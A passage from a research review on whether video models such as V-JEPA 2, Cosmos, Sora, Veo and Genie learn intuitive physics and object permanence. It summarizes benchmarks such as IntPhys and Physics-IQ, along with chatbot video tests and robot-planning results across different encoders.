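Training on containers also raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, a gain of 33 pairs out of 360. To test whether the model improved because it had learned to keep track of hidden objects, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies of the predictor on similar scenes without the special masks over the opened box. In one version objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in every frame.

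The table gives IntPhys scores under two rules. The first uses two context frames, and the second keeps the lowest error over several context lengths, as Garrido and colleagues did. The last two columns show how often the predictor favoured a hidden ball.

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Moving ball at 1.07 s | Ball in a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released ViT-H) | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | At most 17% |
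| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
| Normal motion | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | At most 30% |
| No motion | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | At most 30% |
| Random jumps | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | At most 30% |

Learning about containers cannot explain the gain, because the version with normal motion gained slightly more without learning to keep a ball in a box. With two context frames, normal motion produced a gain of 10.1 points. Scenes with random jumps produced 4.5 of those points, probably because the model adapted to simple rendered pictures, since no object in those scenes persists in any useful way from one frame to the next. Scenes in which objects stay put added another 5.1 points, and motion added almost nothing.

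The order changes under the other rule, with stationary objects adding nothing beyond the random jumps and motion adding two to three points. Xie and Alanwar's version of this rule gives the released model a much lower score than Garrido and colleagues reported for V-JEPA models, so its scores are useful only for comparing models within the study.

IntPhys scores can therefore rise without a matching improvement in memory for hidden objects. They can also fall when memory improves, as they did for the models trained on real hands, which scored 27% and 31%, below chance. Training on containers did not improve the score on IntPhys 2, where ViT-H stayed between 51% and 54%.

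The random-jump scenes raise doubts about the belief probe as well. After training on them, the predictor favoured a hidden stationary ball in 88% to 100% of scenes, although the training had not taught it that objects stay put, since only the background did. It may have become better at reproducing this kind of picture, or learned to copy earlier patches. The probe's results after training on rendered scenes are therefore weaker evidence of object permanence than the near-perfect scores suggest.

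### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar tested VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, by comparing the band it reconstructed with the actual pixels in each world. The large version kept track of the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and lost the smaller ones almost at once. VideoMAE was trained on different videos than V-JEPA 2, so the result does not show that pixel reconstruction caused the failure.

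Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos with a different method because it predicts video in chunks of about a second and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. They measured how much more probable a ball was than an empty space under the model when the box opened, then subtracted the same quantity for a control. The result is in nats, a logarithmic unit in which each additional nat multiplies the ratio of probabilities by about 2.7.

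With a stationary box, the evidence for the ball was 20.7 nats higher after 1.07 seconds, and 18.7 nats higher after 2.13 seconds, than in a control scene where a ball left the frame as the box closed. With a moving box, it was 2.7 and 10.3 nats lower than in the control. After 1.07 seconds, the evidence was 20.1 nats higher for the moving box than for a box that had never held a ball, so that comparison alone would have suggested memory. Cosmos seems to have predicted a ball somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the box.

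This model also ran at a lower resolution than it was trained on, and each condition had only 30 scenes. Still, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 learned from large video collections in very different ways, and both failed to keep track of a ball in a moving container.

### Limits of the study

One program rendered all the ball and box scenes, and the ball always moved in a straight line at the same speed. With 60 scenes per point, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Xie and Alanwar have not compared two versions of a real scene in which one object hides another. They tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks, where its prediction error followed the amount of motion and not the moments that people found surprising. Few of those moments came just as a closed hand opened, so the films are a weak test of memory for hidden objects.

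The study also leaves out both V-JEPA 2.1 and the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls robots, as well as every model with an image-trained encoder. It therefore cannot show whether a video-trained encoder helps a predictor remember hidden objects. DINO-world would be a useful comparison because its predictor receives only earlier frames, so it cannot fill in a patch from neighbouring patches in the same frame.

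### Earlier models with built-in permanence

Earlier models with a built-in list of objects could keep a hidden object on that list. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such model, ADEPT. A neural network turns each frame into a list of objects with approximate shapes, positions and speeds. ADEPT keeps many guesses about the state of the scene and uses a physics engine to simulate each one forward to the next frame. It then gives more weight to the guesses that match that frame.

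A ball behind a screen remains in these guesses because the engine keeps simulating it. ADEPT assigns a very low probability to an object vanishing, so its surprise measure rises when the screen comes down and the ball is missing. On such scenes it scored 83%, while three neural networks without object records scored 50% to 52%. Smith and colleagues supplied most of the relevant physics, so ADEPT shows how a system can use object permanence, but not how one could learn it from video.

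*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) presents PLATO, a model that has to learn how objects behave. PLATO describes each object with 16 numbers, stores the descriptions from earlier frames and predicts the next ones. It scored 67.8% on object persistence, compared with 51% for a similar model that described the whole scene with one list of numbers. PLATO showed clear effects across the five concepts tested after training on as little as 28 hours of simulated video.

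However, PLATO's input included the outline of every object and which outlines belonged to the same object over time. This information helped considerably but was not sufficient, since an untrained version showed no effect. PLATO needed far less video than V-JEPA, but it was given much of what V-JEPA has to infer from the picture.

Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, removed the need for outlines. Their model, Loci-Looped, learns to divide a scene into objects and updates each object's description by

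$G_t = \alpha\,\tilde G_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat G_t$

where $\tilde G_t$ comes from the current frame and $\hat G_t$ is the model's own prediction. The model learns to choose $\alpha$ for each object. When a ball goes behind a screen, $\alpha$ can fall to zero, and the prediction alone carries the ball forward. Loci-Looped successfully tracked 96.6% of the objects it had picked up before they were hidden, compared with 7.4% for a version without this direct route for its predictions.

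It learned this from 1,000 simple synthetic videos and a picture of the empty background. The objects moved at constant speed and stayed hidden for about ten frames on average, so the task was much narrower than natural video. Xie and Alanwar have not yet run their belief probe on a model with built-in memory. They say they would add this test first, because it would show how high a model that does keep track of hidden objects can score.

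## Physical accuracy of generated video

V-JEPA 2's predictions are lists of numbers, so checking whether they include a ball hidden behind a screen takes an elaborate test. A video generator's prediction is a clip, which anyone can watch to see whether the ball comes out. But each clip is only one sample of the model's output, and it may look right because the model copied a familiar pattern or wrong for reasons unrelated to physics.

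### Why developers expect physics to follow from realism

Developers train generators to reproduce real video. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from clips, while VideoPoet, an older Google model, builds a clip piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence. Both kinds of training penalise a broken physical law only if it makes the result differ from the real clip. Once trained, a generator produces video from a text description, often with an opening frame or a few seconds of video to continue.

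*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* presents an argument for expecting video models to learn physics. The next frame is hard to predict, the argument goes, without knowing how objects move, that they fall down and not up, and that juice changes the colour of water, and language models learned syntax from a task just as simple. Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) attributes "some understanding of physics and motion" to the company's Gen-2 generator, on the grounds that it could not otherwise make realistic short videos. In Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), an article on world models, Zhu Jun, the founder of the video-generation company Shengshu Technology, says that internet video teaches basic facts, such as that objects do not vanish and cups do not float upwards. Zhu thinks models need recordings of robots at work to learn precise consequences,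 such as whether a grip will slip.

Sceptics reply that a model that only observes cannot intervene, so it has trouble telling causes from correlations. They also argue that a model can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns from its training data. The way training error is calculated gives some support to the second objection. A ball 10 pixels across covers about 0.16% of a frame that is 224 pixels square. If every pixel counts equally, a model that omits the ball but draws the carpet around it well will have a lower error than one that draws the ball well but the carpet badly.

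### Physics-IQ

Saman Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built the Physics-IQ benchmark to test video generators on real events. They filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of dominoes, and in others a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. Three fixed cameras recorded each scenario twice, producing 396 eight-second videos.

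A generator has to continue the first three seconds of a video for another five. Some models can use several frames of the opening, while others receive only its last frame and a description that does not reveal the outcome. The researchers chose that last frame by hand. For the dominoes, it shows the first one tipping but not yet touching the second.

The scoring program marks every pixel whose brightness changes noticeably from one frame to the next, and compares these motion maps for the real and the generated video. Three of the four measures divide the area where both maps show motion by the area where either does:

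- **Where** things move, at any time during the five seconds.
- **Where and when** they move, compared frame by frame.
- **Where and how much** they move, which separates a pendulum that keeps crossing one spot from a ball that passes it once.

The fourth measure is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two videos, which also catches errors such as an object changing colour.

If a real ball rolls 200 pixels in five seconds and the generated ball rolls 100 pixels along the same line, the first measure gives about 50%. The second gives close to 0%, because after the first moments the balls are never in the same place at the same time.

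Even two real takes differ, through small changes in friction or in the way an object is released, so the agreement between them counts as 100. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, write the original score as

$S = \dfrac{1}{3}\left(\dfrac{v_1}{r_1} + \dfrac{v_2}{r_2} + \dfrac{v_3}{r_3}\right) - (v_4 - r_4)$

where $v_1$ to $v_4$ are the model's average results on the four measures and $r_1$ to $r_4$ are those of the second real take. These are some of the first results:

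| Video | Where | Where and when | Where and how much | Pixel error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real take | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 0.002 | 100 |
| VideoPoet, from several frames | 0.204 | 0.164 | 0.137 | 0.010 | 29.5 |
| Runway Gen 3, from one frame | 0.201 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, from one frame | 0.141 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 20.3 |
| Sora, from one frame | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 10.0 |

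VideoPoet scored 9 points higher when given several frames instead of one, and Lumiere, the other model tested both ways, scored 4 points higher. A single frame does not show how fast things are moving, so the model has to estimate it. Because all the models had learned from video, these gains show the value of seeing motion when making a prediction, not the value of training on video.

Motion maps are a crude measure of physical accuracy, but people's judgments mostly agreed with them. For 25 of the scenarios, the researchers asked people which of two clips was more physically plausible. People chose a model's clip over the real one in 3 of 200 comparisons. In three of the four comparisons between models, they preferred the model with the higher score, and in the fourth the two models had nearly equal scores.

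### Visual realism and physical accuracy

Motamed and colleagues measured realism by asking the chatbot Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the generated video from a pair. Sora's clips were the most convincing but had the lowest physics score. The chatbot identified them only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Across the eight systems, realism and physics scores had a correlation of −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

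The researchers conclude that the two are unrelated, but the data can't establish that. With only eight systems, a correlation must be above about 0.7 or below about -0.7 to be statistically significant. The result also depends heavily on Sora, without which the correlation is about +0.2. Sora often cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the motion maps register a cut as movement across the whole frame. Its low score therefore reflects these cuts as well as errors in physics.

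The study's examples are enough to support the narrower conclusion that a clip can look real and still be physically wrong. Runway Gen 3 should have shown a burning match going into water, but it produced a photorealistic sequence in which a candle appeared from nowhere and lit up. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because most pool tables are green. In both cases, the models seem to have replaced what was in the scene with a more common pattern.

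Realism and physical accuracy can also improve together. *Phantom* (2026) describes a generator that predicts hidden features of the physical dynamics along with the picture, and reports that this improved both the physical consistency and the overall realism of its videos.

### Newer models and a corrected test

The first study's scores are now mostly out of date. Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer generators, each starting from a single frame. With the original prompts and scoring, the open model Wan 2.2 scored 35.4, compared with 22.8 for the best single-frame model in the first study. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, more than four times the original Sora's score.

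They mainly wanted to audit the benchmark, and two of its creators advised them. Of the 198 videos that models have to continue, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained motion unrelated to the physical effect, such as a turning apparatus. Some descriptions were false. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but the platform was still and the brush rotated on it. Another description omitted the speed of a tennis ball that rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. In one model's video, the ball stopped short of the duck, as a real ball might if it were slow.

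Rädsch and colleagues corrected the descriptions and adapted them to the format that each model's developer recommends. They also asked explicitly for a fixed camera, a realistic scientific demonstration and nothing beyond the described set-up. They removed the irrelevant motion from the reference videos and scored each video separately:

$s = \dfrac{1}{4}\left(\dfrac{v_1}{r_1} + \dfrac{v_2}{r_2} + \dfrac{v_3}{r_3} + \dfrac{r_4}{v_4}\right)$

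Each ratio is capped at 1. The new formula gives pixel errors much more weight. If a model's pixel error is 0.010 and the real takes differ by 0.002, the old formula subtracts 0.8 points. Under the new one, the model gets only a fifth of the credit for that measure and loses 20 points out of 100.

The table shows the corrected scores, averaged over four runs. The last two columns are for the new prompts.

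| Model | Original prompts | New prompts | Where | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos 3 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

Sora 2 gained 11 points from better prompts alone, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. The model was the same in both tests, so the first score underestimated what it had learned about physics. But a reworded prompt can also give the model part of the outcome. The new tennis ball prompt, for example, specifies that the ball hits the duck.

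Every model reproduces where objects move more accurately than when they move. Some of that gap must arise because the opening frame doesn't show how fast objects are moving. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the timing of an object that falls from rest doesn't depend on an unknown starting speed.

Any of these scores can change over time. On the corrected benchmark with the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025, the highest score in the study, but only 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. Companies can change a hosted model, or the software around it, without changing its name, so outsiders can't tell whether the model itself got worse.

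Developers have also begun to optimize for Physics-IQ. A 2025 competition centered on it, and Rädsch and colleagues list several methods designed or tuned with its score in mind. A higher score may therefore overstate how much models have improved at physics in general.

### Tests that accept more than one correct future

Even with better prompts, comparing a generated video with a single recording can penalize physically correct motion. A generated ball that rolls more slowly than the filmed one may obey every law of physics and still get a low score. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) avoids this in 40 controlled tasks by measuring quantities such as positions and angles in the generated video and checking whether they have the right relation to one another. For example, a ball dropped from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 over successive equal time intervals,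 whatever the scale of the picture. The eight generators in the study were better at keeping a video coherent over time than at passing these tests, and their results varied a lot between areas of physics.

Another option is to have a chatbot judge each clip. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) tested this by having three chatbots choose the most physically plausible of two, four or eight generated clips, then scoring the chosen clips on Physics-IQ Verified. If the chatbots could recognise better physics, scores should have risen with the number of clips to choose from, but they did not rise consistently for any chatbot.

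### Simulated balls outside the training range

People outside the company don't know which events a commercial video generator was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether it has learned a physical law or is reproducing a remembered example. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, removed this uncertainty by training diffusion models on videos from their own two-dimensional simulator, which shows plain shapes without textures. The events, such as a ball moving at constant speed, colliding with another or falling, follow laws of classical mechanics, including inertia and the conservation of energy. Because these laws determine the outcome of each event, the researchers could measure exactly how far each generated video departed from it.

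The models received the first frames of a video and had to predict the rest. Kang and colleagues tested them in three situations, with different results:

- When the test events came from the same range as the training events, the models generalised perfectly.
- When the test combined familiar elements in new ways, the models improved measurably as the researchers scaled up.
- When the test events lay outside the training range, the models failed, and scaling up did not fix this.

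Kang and colleagues found that their video models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule, which they call "case-based" generalisation. For example, if a model had been trained only on balls moving at between 40 and 100 pixels a second, and the opening frames of a test showed one moving at 20, the model would speed the ball up towards 40 instead of keeping it at 20, as the law of inertia requires.

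They also found that colour mattered most in determining what counted as "closest" for the models, followed by size, velocity and shape. If all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, this order predicts that a model would treat a blue ball more like a square. Colour has no effect on how these objects move, so a model that had learned the physical laws would ignore it. DINO-WM was similarly oversensitive to colour in Hristov and colleagues' tests.

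The study is good evidence that a model can generate accurate video without learning a general physical law. Inside the training range, the models' output was indistinguishable from that of a model that had learned one. The difference appeared only in tests outside that range.

Researchers disagree about what this implies for larger models. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for a generator to discover fundamental laws. Motamed and colleagues cite the same experiments as a sign that video models can acquire physical laws given enough data. The results fit either reading, depending on whether "acquiring a law" includes applying it to unfamiliar cases. In practice, the answer may depend on what the training data covers. If a generator is trained on much of the internet's video, that data will include examples similar to most everyday events, so copying will usually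 work and be hard to detect. Copying should fail on rare combinations, such as a duck in a row of dominoes, which is why Motamed and colleagues chose such scenarios.

The experiment is also limited because its models learned only from videos of simple shapes. A model trained on much more varied video might generalise differently.

*Apple-π* (2026) extends the question to events governed by several laws in sequence. When a ball rolls off a table, its speed at the edge determines where it lands, so the model has to carry the result of one stage into the next. Video models generally did worse on such sequences than on events governed by a single law. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same. The study interprets its results to mean that current models have learned typical motions for separate laws but are poor at carrying the state of the scene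 from one stage to the next, which fits Kang and colleagues' account. Failure on real scenes may have a different cause, because a model that misjudges an object's position will predict the wrong path even if it has learned the right law.

### Veo 3 and the language model in front of it

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a more favourable case for generators. It argues that Veo 3, the company's own model, can do many tasks it was not specifically trained to do, including some that involve physical properties and tool use. The researchers prompted the model and examined the eight-second videos it produced.

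For physics, the weak point of this method is that a language model rewrites the prompt before the video generator receives it. The researchers treat the two models as a single system and acknowledge that in some tasks the solution probably comes from the language model. If someone asks what happens when a stone and a cork drop into water, the language model could add that the stone sinks and the cork floats, and the generator would only have to illustrate that. A correct video is therefore evidence about the whole system, and crediting the generator with the physics would require testing what the language model can answer by itself.

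Veo 3's successes show that a generator can produce the right event in at least some unfamiliar tasks, but not how reliably it does so. Physics-IQ's original comparison did not include any version of Veo. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) write in *Genie 3* that Veo 2 and Veo 3 have a deep understanding of intuitive physics, which goes considerably further than this evidence.

### Objects out of view in Genie 3 and Genie 4

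Genie is Google DeepMind's series of interactive world models. The user moves through a generated scene, and the model produces each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest action. If the user turns away from a tree and then back, the model has to draw the same tree, so Genie is a practical test of whether a model preserves objects that are out of sight.

According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, Genie 3 stays largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. In their example, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view. Genie 3 does this without the explicit three-dimensional model of the scene that other methods build, and its developers call the consistency an emergent capability.

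Trees are an easy case, though, because they stay in place. If a ball rolls behind a wall while the user looks elsewhere, it has to come out in a new place. Moving objects were also harder than still ones for V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos in Xie and Alanwar's tests.

The problem persists in Genie 4, which Science and Technology Daily dates to 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists among the model's limitations that "object permanence can shift or drift over time". The drift is more noticeable in long simulations, after several complicated prompted changes, and when the user moves around the scene. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, but its developers present it as more realistic.

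Genie 4 also relies on other models from the Gemini family, which interpret the user's prompts, plan events and help keep the simulation coherent. As with Veo 3, a plausible chain of cause and effect may therefore come partly from a model trained on text. Neither announcement reports how often objects change or disappear, and the Genie 4 recordings are shortened. The developers' admission that objects drift is more informative than the demonstrations, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a fault.

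## Video-trained encoders in chatbots and robots

In a chatbot or a robot, the vision encoder is one part of a larger system, and the other parts can make up for what it lacks. When researchers gave the same language model different encoders, the video-trained one did best on questions about motion, though only by a few points. Results for robots are less consistent. A model trained on photographs performed better in one comparison of encoders, while models trained mostly on video performed better in another.

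### How a chatbot receives video

Most chatbots have no video encoder. As Assran and colleagues explain, an image encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP usually processes each sampled video frame separately. A small network called a projector then converts the resulting features into the form the language model uses for words. Developers choose these encoders mainly because training on captioned pictures has already made their features correspond closely to language.

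The language model receives the frames in order, so in principle it can serve as a temporal module, but it can compare only the frames it gets. Two of the chatbots tested in *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) received two frames per second, so a brief collision could fall between frames.

### One language model with four encoders

Assran and colleagues built four chatbots that differed only in their encoder. All four used the same 7-billion-parameter language model and the same 18 million training examples of images or videos paired with text. They kept the encoders frozen and trained the projector on captions, then trained the projector and language model together on questions about images and videos. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

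| Test | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Video Pairs | 22.4 | 26.2 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| TemporalBench | 26.8 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| TVBench | 47.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| TOMATO | 32.0 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| TempCompass | 62.3 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| MVBench | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Perception Test | 67.1 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 |

V-JEPA 2 is the only one of the four encoders trained mainly on video. Its lead over the best image encoder is largest on TemporalBench, Minimal Video Pairs and TVBench, which focus on changes over time. It also leads by 3 points on MVBench, where a single frame is often enough to answer the question, so its advantage may not come entirely from understanding motion. The encoders also differ in size, resolution and training data, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

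The result is notable because V-JEPA 2 learned without any text, while SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned from captions. Still, all four chatbots scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on Minimal Video Pairs.

Punzo and colleagues avoided this kind of test because the added language training means the score no longer measures only what the frozen encoder contains. For example, a larger version of Assran and colleagues' chatbot, with 88.5 million training examples and a different language model, scored 44.5% on Minimal Video Pairs, a gain of 13 points. Unfreezing the encoder had added less than 3 points in the smaller set-up, so most of the gain probably came from the extra examples and the new language model, which together mattered more than the choice of encoder.

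V-JEPA 2 can also predict people's actions without a language model. Assran and colleagues trained a probe on its encoder and predictor to predict the action that would begin one second later in a kitchen video. The correct action was among the probe's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. An earlier 8-billion-parameter system built around a language model scored 27.6%. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of video training.

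### Shapes that exist only in motion

SpookyBench, the benchmark of noise videos from *Time Blindness*, removes the clues that single frames usually provide. Upadhyay and colleagues made the noise inside a shape move in one direction and the noise around it move in the opposite direction. The shape is easy to see while the video plays but disappears when the video is paused. The 451 videos contain hidden words, objects and moving scenes.

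Six people identified the content about 98% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues report on their project page that more than 25 chatbots all scored 0%. The newest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

Low frame rates do not seem to be the only reason chatbots fail the task. People's accuracy fell from 96% at 30 frames a second to 59% at 10 and 0% at one, so a low rate alone could make the task impossible. But four chatbots that Upadhyay and colleagues tested across the same range scored 0% at every rate.

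Another experiment suggests that the models fail because they do not compare frames. The researchers used a standard program to calculate how each part of the picture moved, then drew boundaries on the frames between areas that moved differently. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59%, and a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, rose to 52%. Both could evidently name many of the shapes once another program had extracted them from the motion. They still failed on almost all the moving scenes, where the calculated boundaries were fragmented.

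Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that current architectures cannot extract such patterns, but their evidence for this is weaker. Two chatbots still scored 0% after training on SpookyBench videos, but they had only 400 training examples. The researchers also trained V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 to detect whether a video contained a moving shape, and both models stayed near 50%, which is chance. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this to architectures that process individual frames, but V-JEPA 2's encoder processes whole clips.

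Image size may partly explain why V-JEPA 2 failed this task despite learning from video. The specks of noise are one to three pixels wide in videos of 960 by 540 pixels, and V-JEPA 2 usually receives much smaller images. Shrinking the videos could blend neighbouring specks and erase the motion.

### Chatbots in 2026

Many other video tests still require little understanding of time. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 benchmarks using recent models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the 51 benchmarks that allowed tests of frame order and missing footage, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. They kept 78% when shown only one continuous tenth of the video. On 35 benchmarks, models scored almost as well without the video as with it.

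Hanif and colleagues tried to avoid such shortcuts with GRIP-V, a set of computer-generated clips of gears, liquids, hidden objects, chess moves and other changing scenes. About four fifths of the questions ask about something that happened during the clip, such as which way a gear turned. Always choosing the most common answer letter gives 28.1%. The researchers adjust for this with

$a_{\text{adj}} = \dfrac{a - b}{1 - b}$

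where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ that of the constant answer. The best of 11 open models, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% correctly, which is 38.2% after adjustment.

Of the five models tested with only the final frame, three lost 14 to 15 points of adjusted accuracy. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the two strongest models in that test by about 10 points. These chatbots therefore use motion and order when a question requires them.

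They did much worse at predicting what would have happened if something had been different. On such questions, eight of the 11 models were within 6 points of the constant-answer baseline. No model could reliably detect clips in which one event broke the rules, such as an illegal chess move. Some almost always answered that nothing was wrong, and others raised many false alarms. A year earlier, Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) had similarly reported that chatbots were better at answering what happened in a video than what might happen next or could have happened instead.

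GRIP-V probably underestimates what these models can do, because Hanif and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible and limited replies to 16 tokens (pieces of words). The frame rate also varied between models, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

Closed models can be far better than open ones on difficult video questions. Song and colleagues selected 840 of the hardest questions from 76 benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 percentage points when all received the same input. Its score rose by about 20 more points when it could use tools. The selection may exaggerate the gap, because Song and colleagues first removed questions that a small open model could answer. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of video training, since the models differ in their language models and size as well as in how they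 process images.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues added a predictor that takes actions into account. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether it succeeded, but they included the gripper's position, angle and opening for every frame. The predictor learned to estimate the features of the next frame from the earlier frames and the gripper's movements.

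People set the task with a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. V-JEPA 2-AC then searches for a movement much as DINO-world's planner did. It generates 800 candidates, predicts the features of the scene after each one, and over 10 rounds refines those whose predicted features are closest to the goal image's. The robot carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

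The program measures closeness by

$\mathcal{E}(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$

where $a$ is the candidate movement, $s$ the gripper's current state, $z$ the features of the current image and $z_g$ those of the goal. The calculation is almost the same as for a surprise score, but here the program looks for the action that makes the difference smallest.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy demonstrations. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings before further training on the collection used for V-JEPA 2-AC. Each figure below comes from 20 attempts.

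| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

In one of the laboratories, a version of the video generator Cosmos trained on the same kind of robot data reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates.

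These are good results for so little robot data, but people did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, because the system had to infer from the image which way the arm would move.

Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. Science and Technology Daily reported that in October 2026 AMI Labs, a company chaired by LeCun, released H-JEPA, a model that makes predictions at several levels. H-JEPA raised the success rate for planning in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%.

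V-JEPA 2-AC provides little evidence that its encoder needed to be trained on video. The encoder processes each frame separately, as an image encoder would, and the new predictor has to learn how the scene changes. The robot tests also don't include a version with an image-trained encoder.

### Planning with image features

*World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (Goswami, Bar and colleagues, 2025) describes DexWM, a similar planner built on DINOv2. Like DINO-world, DexWM keeps the image encoder frozen and trains a predictor on video. The predictor learned from 829 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, together with robot recordings. For each step, it receives the movement of the camera and of 21 points on each hand.

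Predicting features was not enough to keep track of the fingers, which occupy only a small part of the picture. Goswami and colleagues also trained DexWM to locate the fingertips and wrists. With this training, the model placed 60% of hand points within 20 pixels of their true position when predicting four seconds ahead, up from 26%.

The researchers then trained DexWM on about four hours of random movements by a simulated robot hand. In simulation, it succeeded in 72% of reaching attempts, 58% of grasping attempts and 28% of placing attempts. A version without the earlier training on human and robot video succeeded in 18%, 14% and 8%. On a real robot, DexWM grasped the object in 10 of 12 attempts, with no further training on real recordings. This result is not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's grasping results because the robot hands, objects and planning methods differed.

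DexWM shows that a robot can plan successfully with features from DINOv2, an encoder trained only on photographs, as long as the predictor learns from video. Goswami and colleagues tried replacing DINOv2 with four other encoders, including V-JEPA 2. The best encoder varied by task, but DINOv2 did best overall. They caution that some of the others might need more tuning. V-JEPA 2 also required extra layers to fit a predictor designed around DINOv2.

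### Robot policies with different encoders

Many robots instead use a policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. V-JEPA features are now common in these policies. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes one earlier policy that takes them as extra input and another that uses a separate latent-prediction model to guide training. Its own policy predicts future V-JEPA features as it chooses actions.

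In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare encoders in a more controlled way. Their policy has a frozen encoder, a predictor of future features and a component that generates movements. They changed the encoder but kept the demonstrations, the design of the other components and the amount of training the same. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which alters those tasks in ways not seen in training, for example by moving the camera or changing the lighting.

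| Frozen encoder | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Plus, camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 94.9 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| DINOv3 | 93.4 | 64.3 | 28.5 |
| InternVideo3 | 93.1 | 68.6 | 60.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.9 | 74.2 | 52.9 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 70.0 |

The encoders barely differ on familiar tasks, but the V-JEPA models are clearly better when conditions change. Training on video does not fully explain this advantage, because InternVideo3, an encoder built for video understanding, is less than 2 points ahead of DINOv2 on LIBERO-Plus. V-JEPA 2.1 learned from both video and the same 142 million photographs as DINOv2, so V-JEPA 2's 7-point lead is better evidence for video training than V-JEPA 2.1's 12-point lead.

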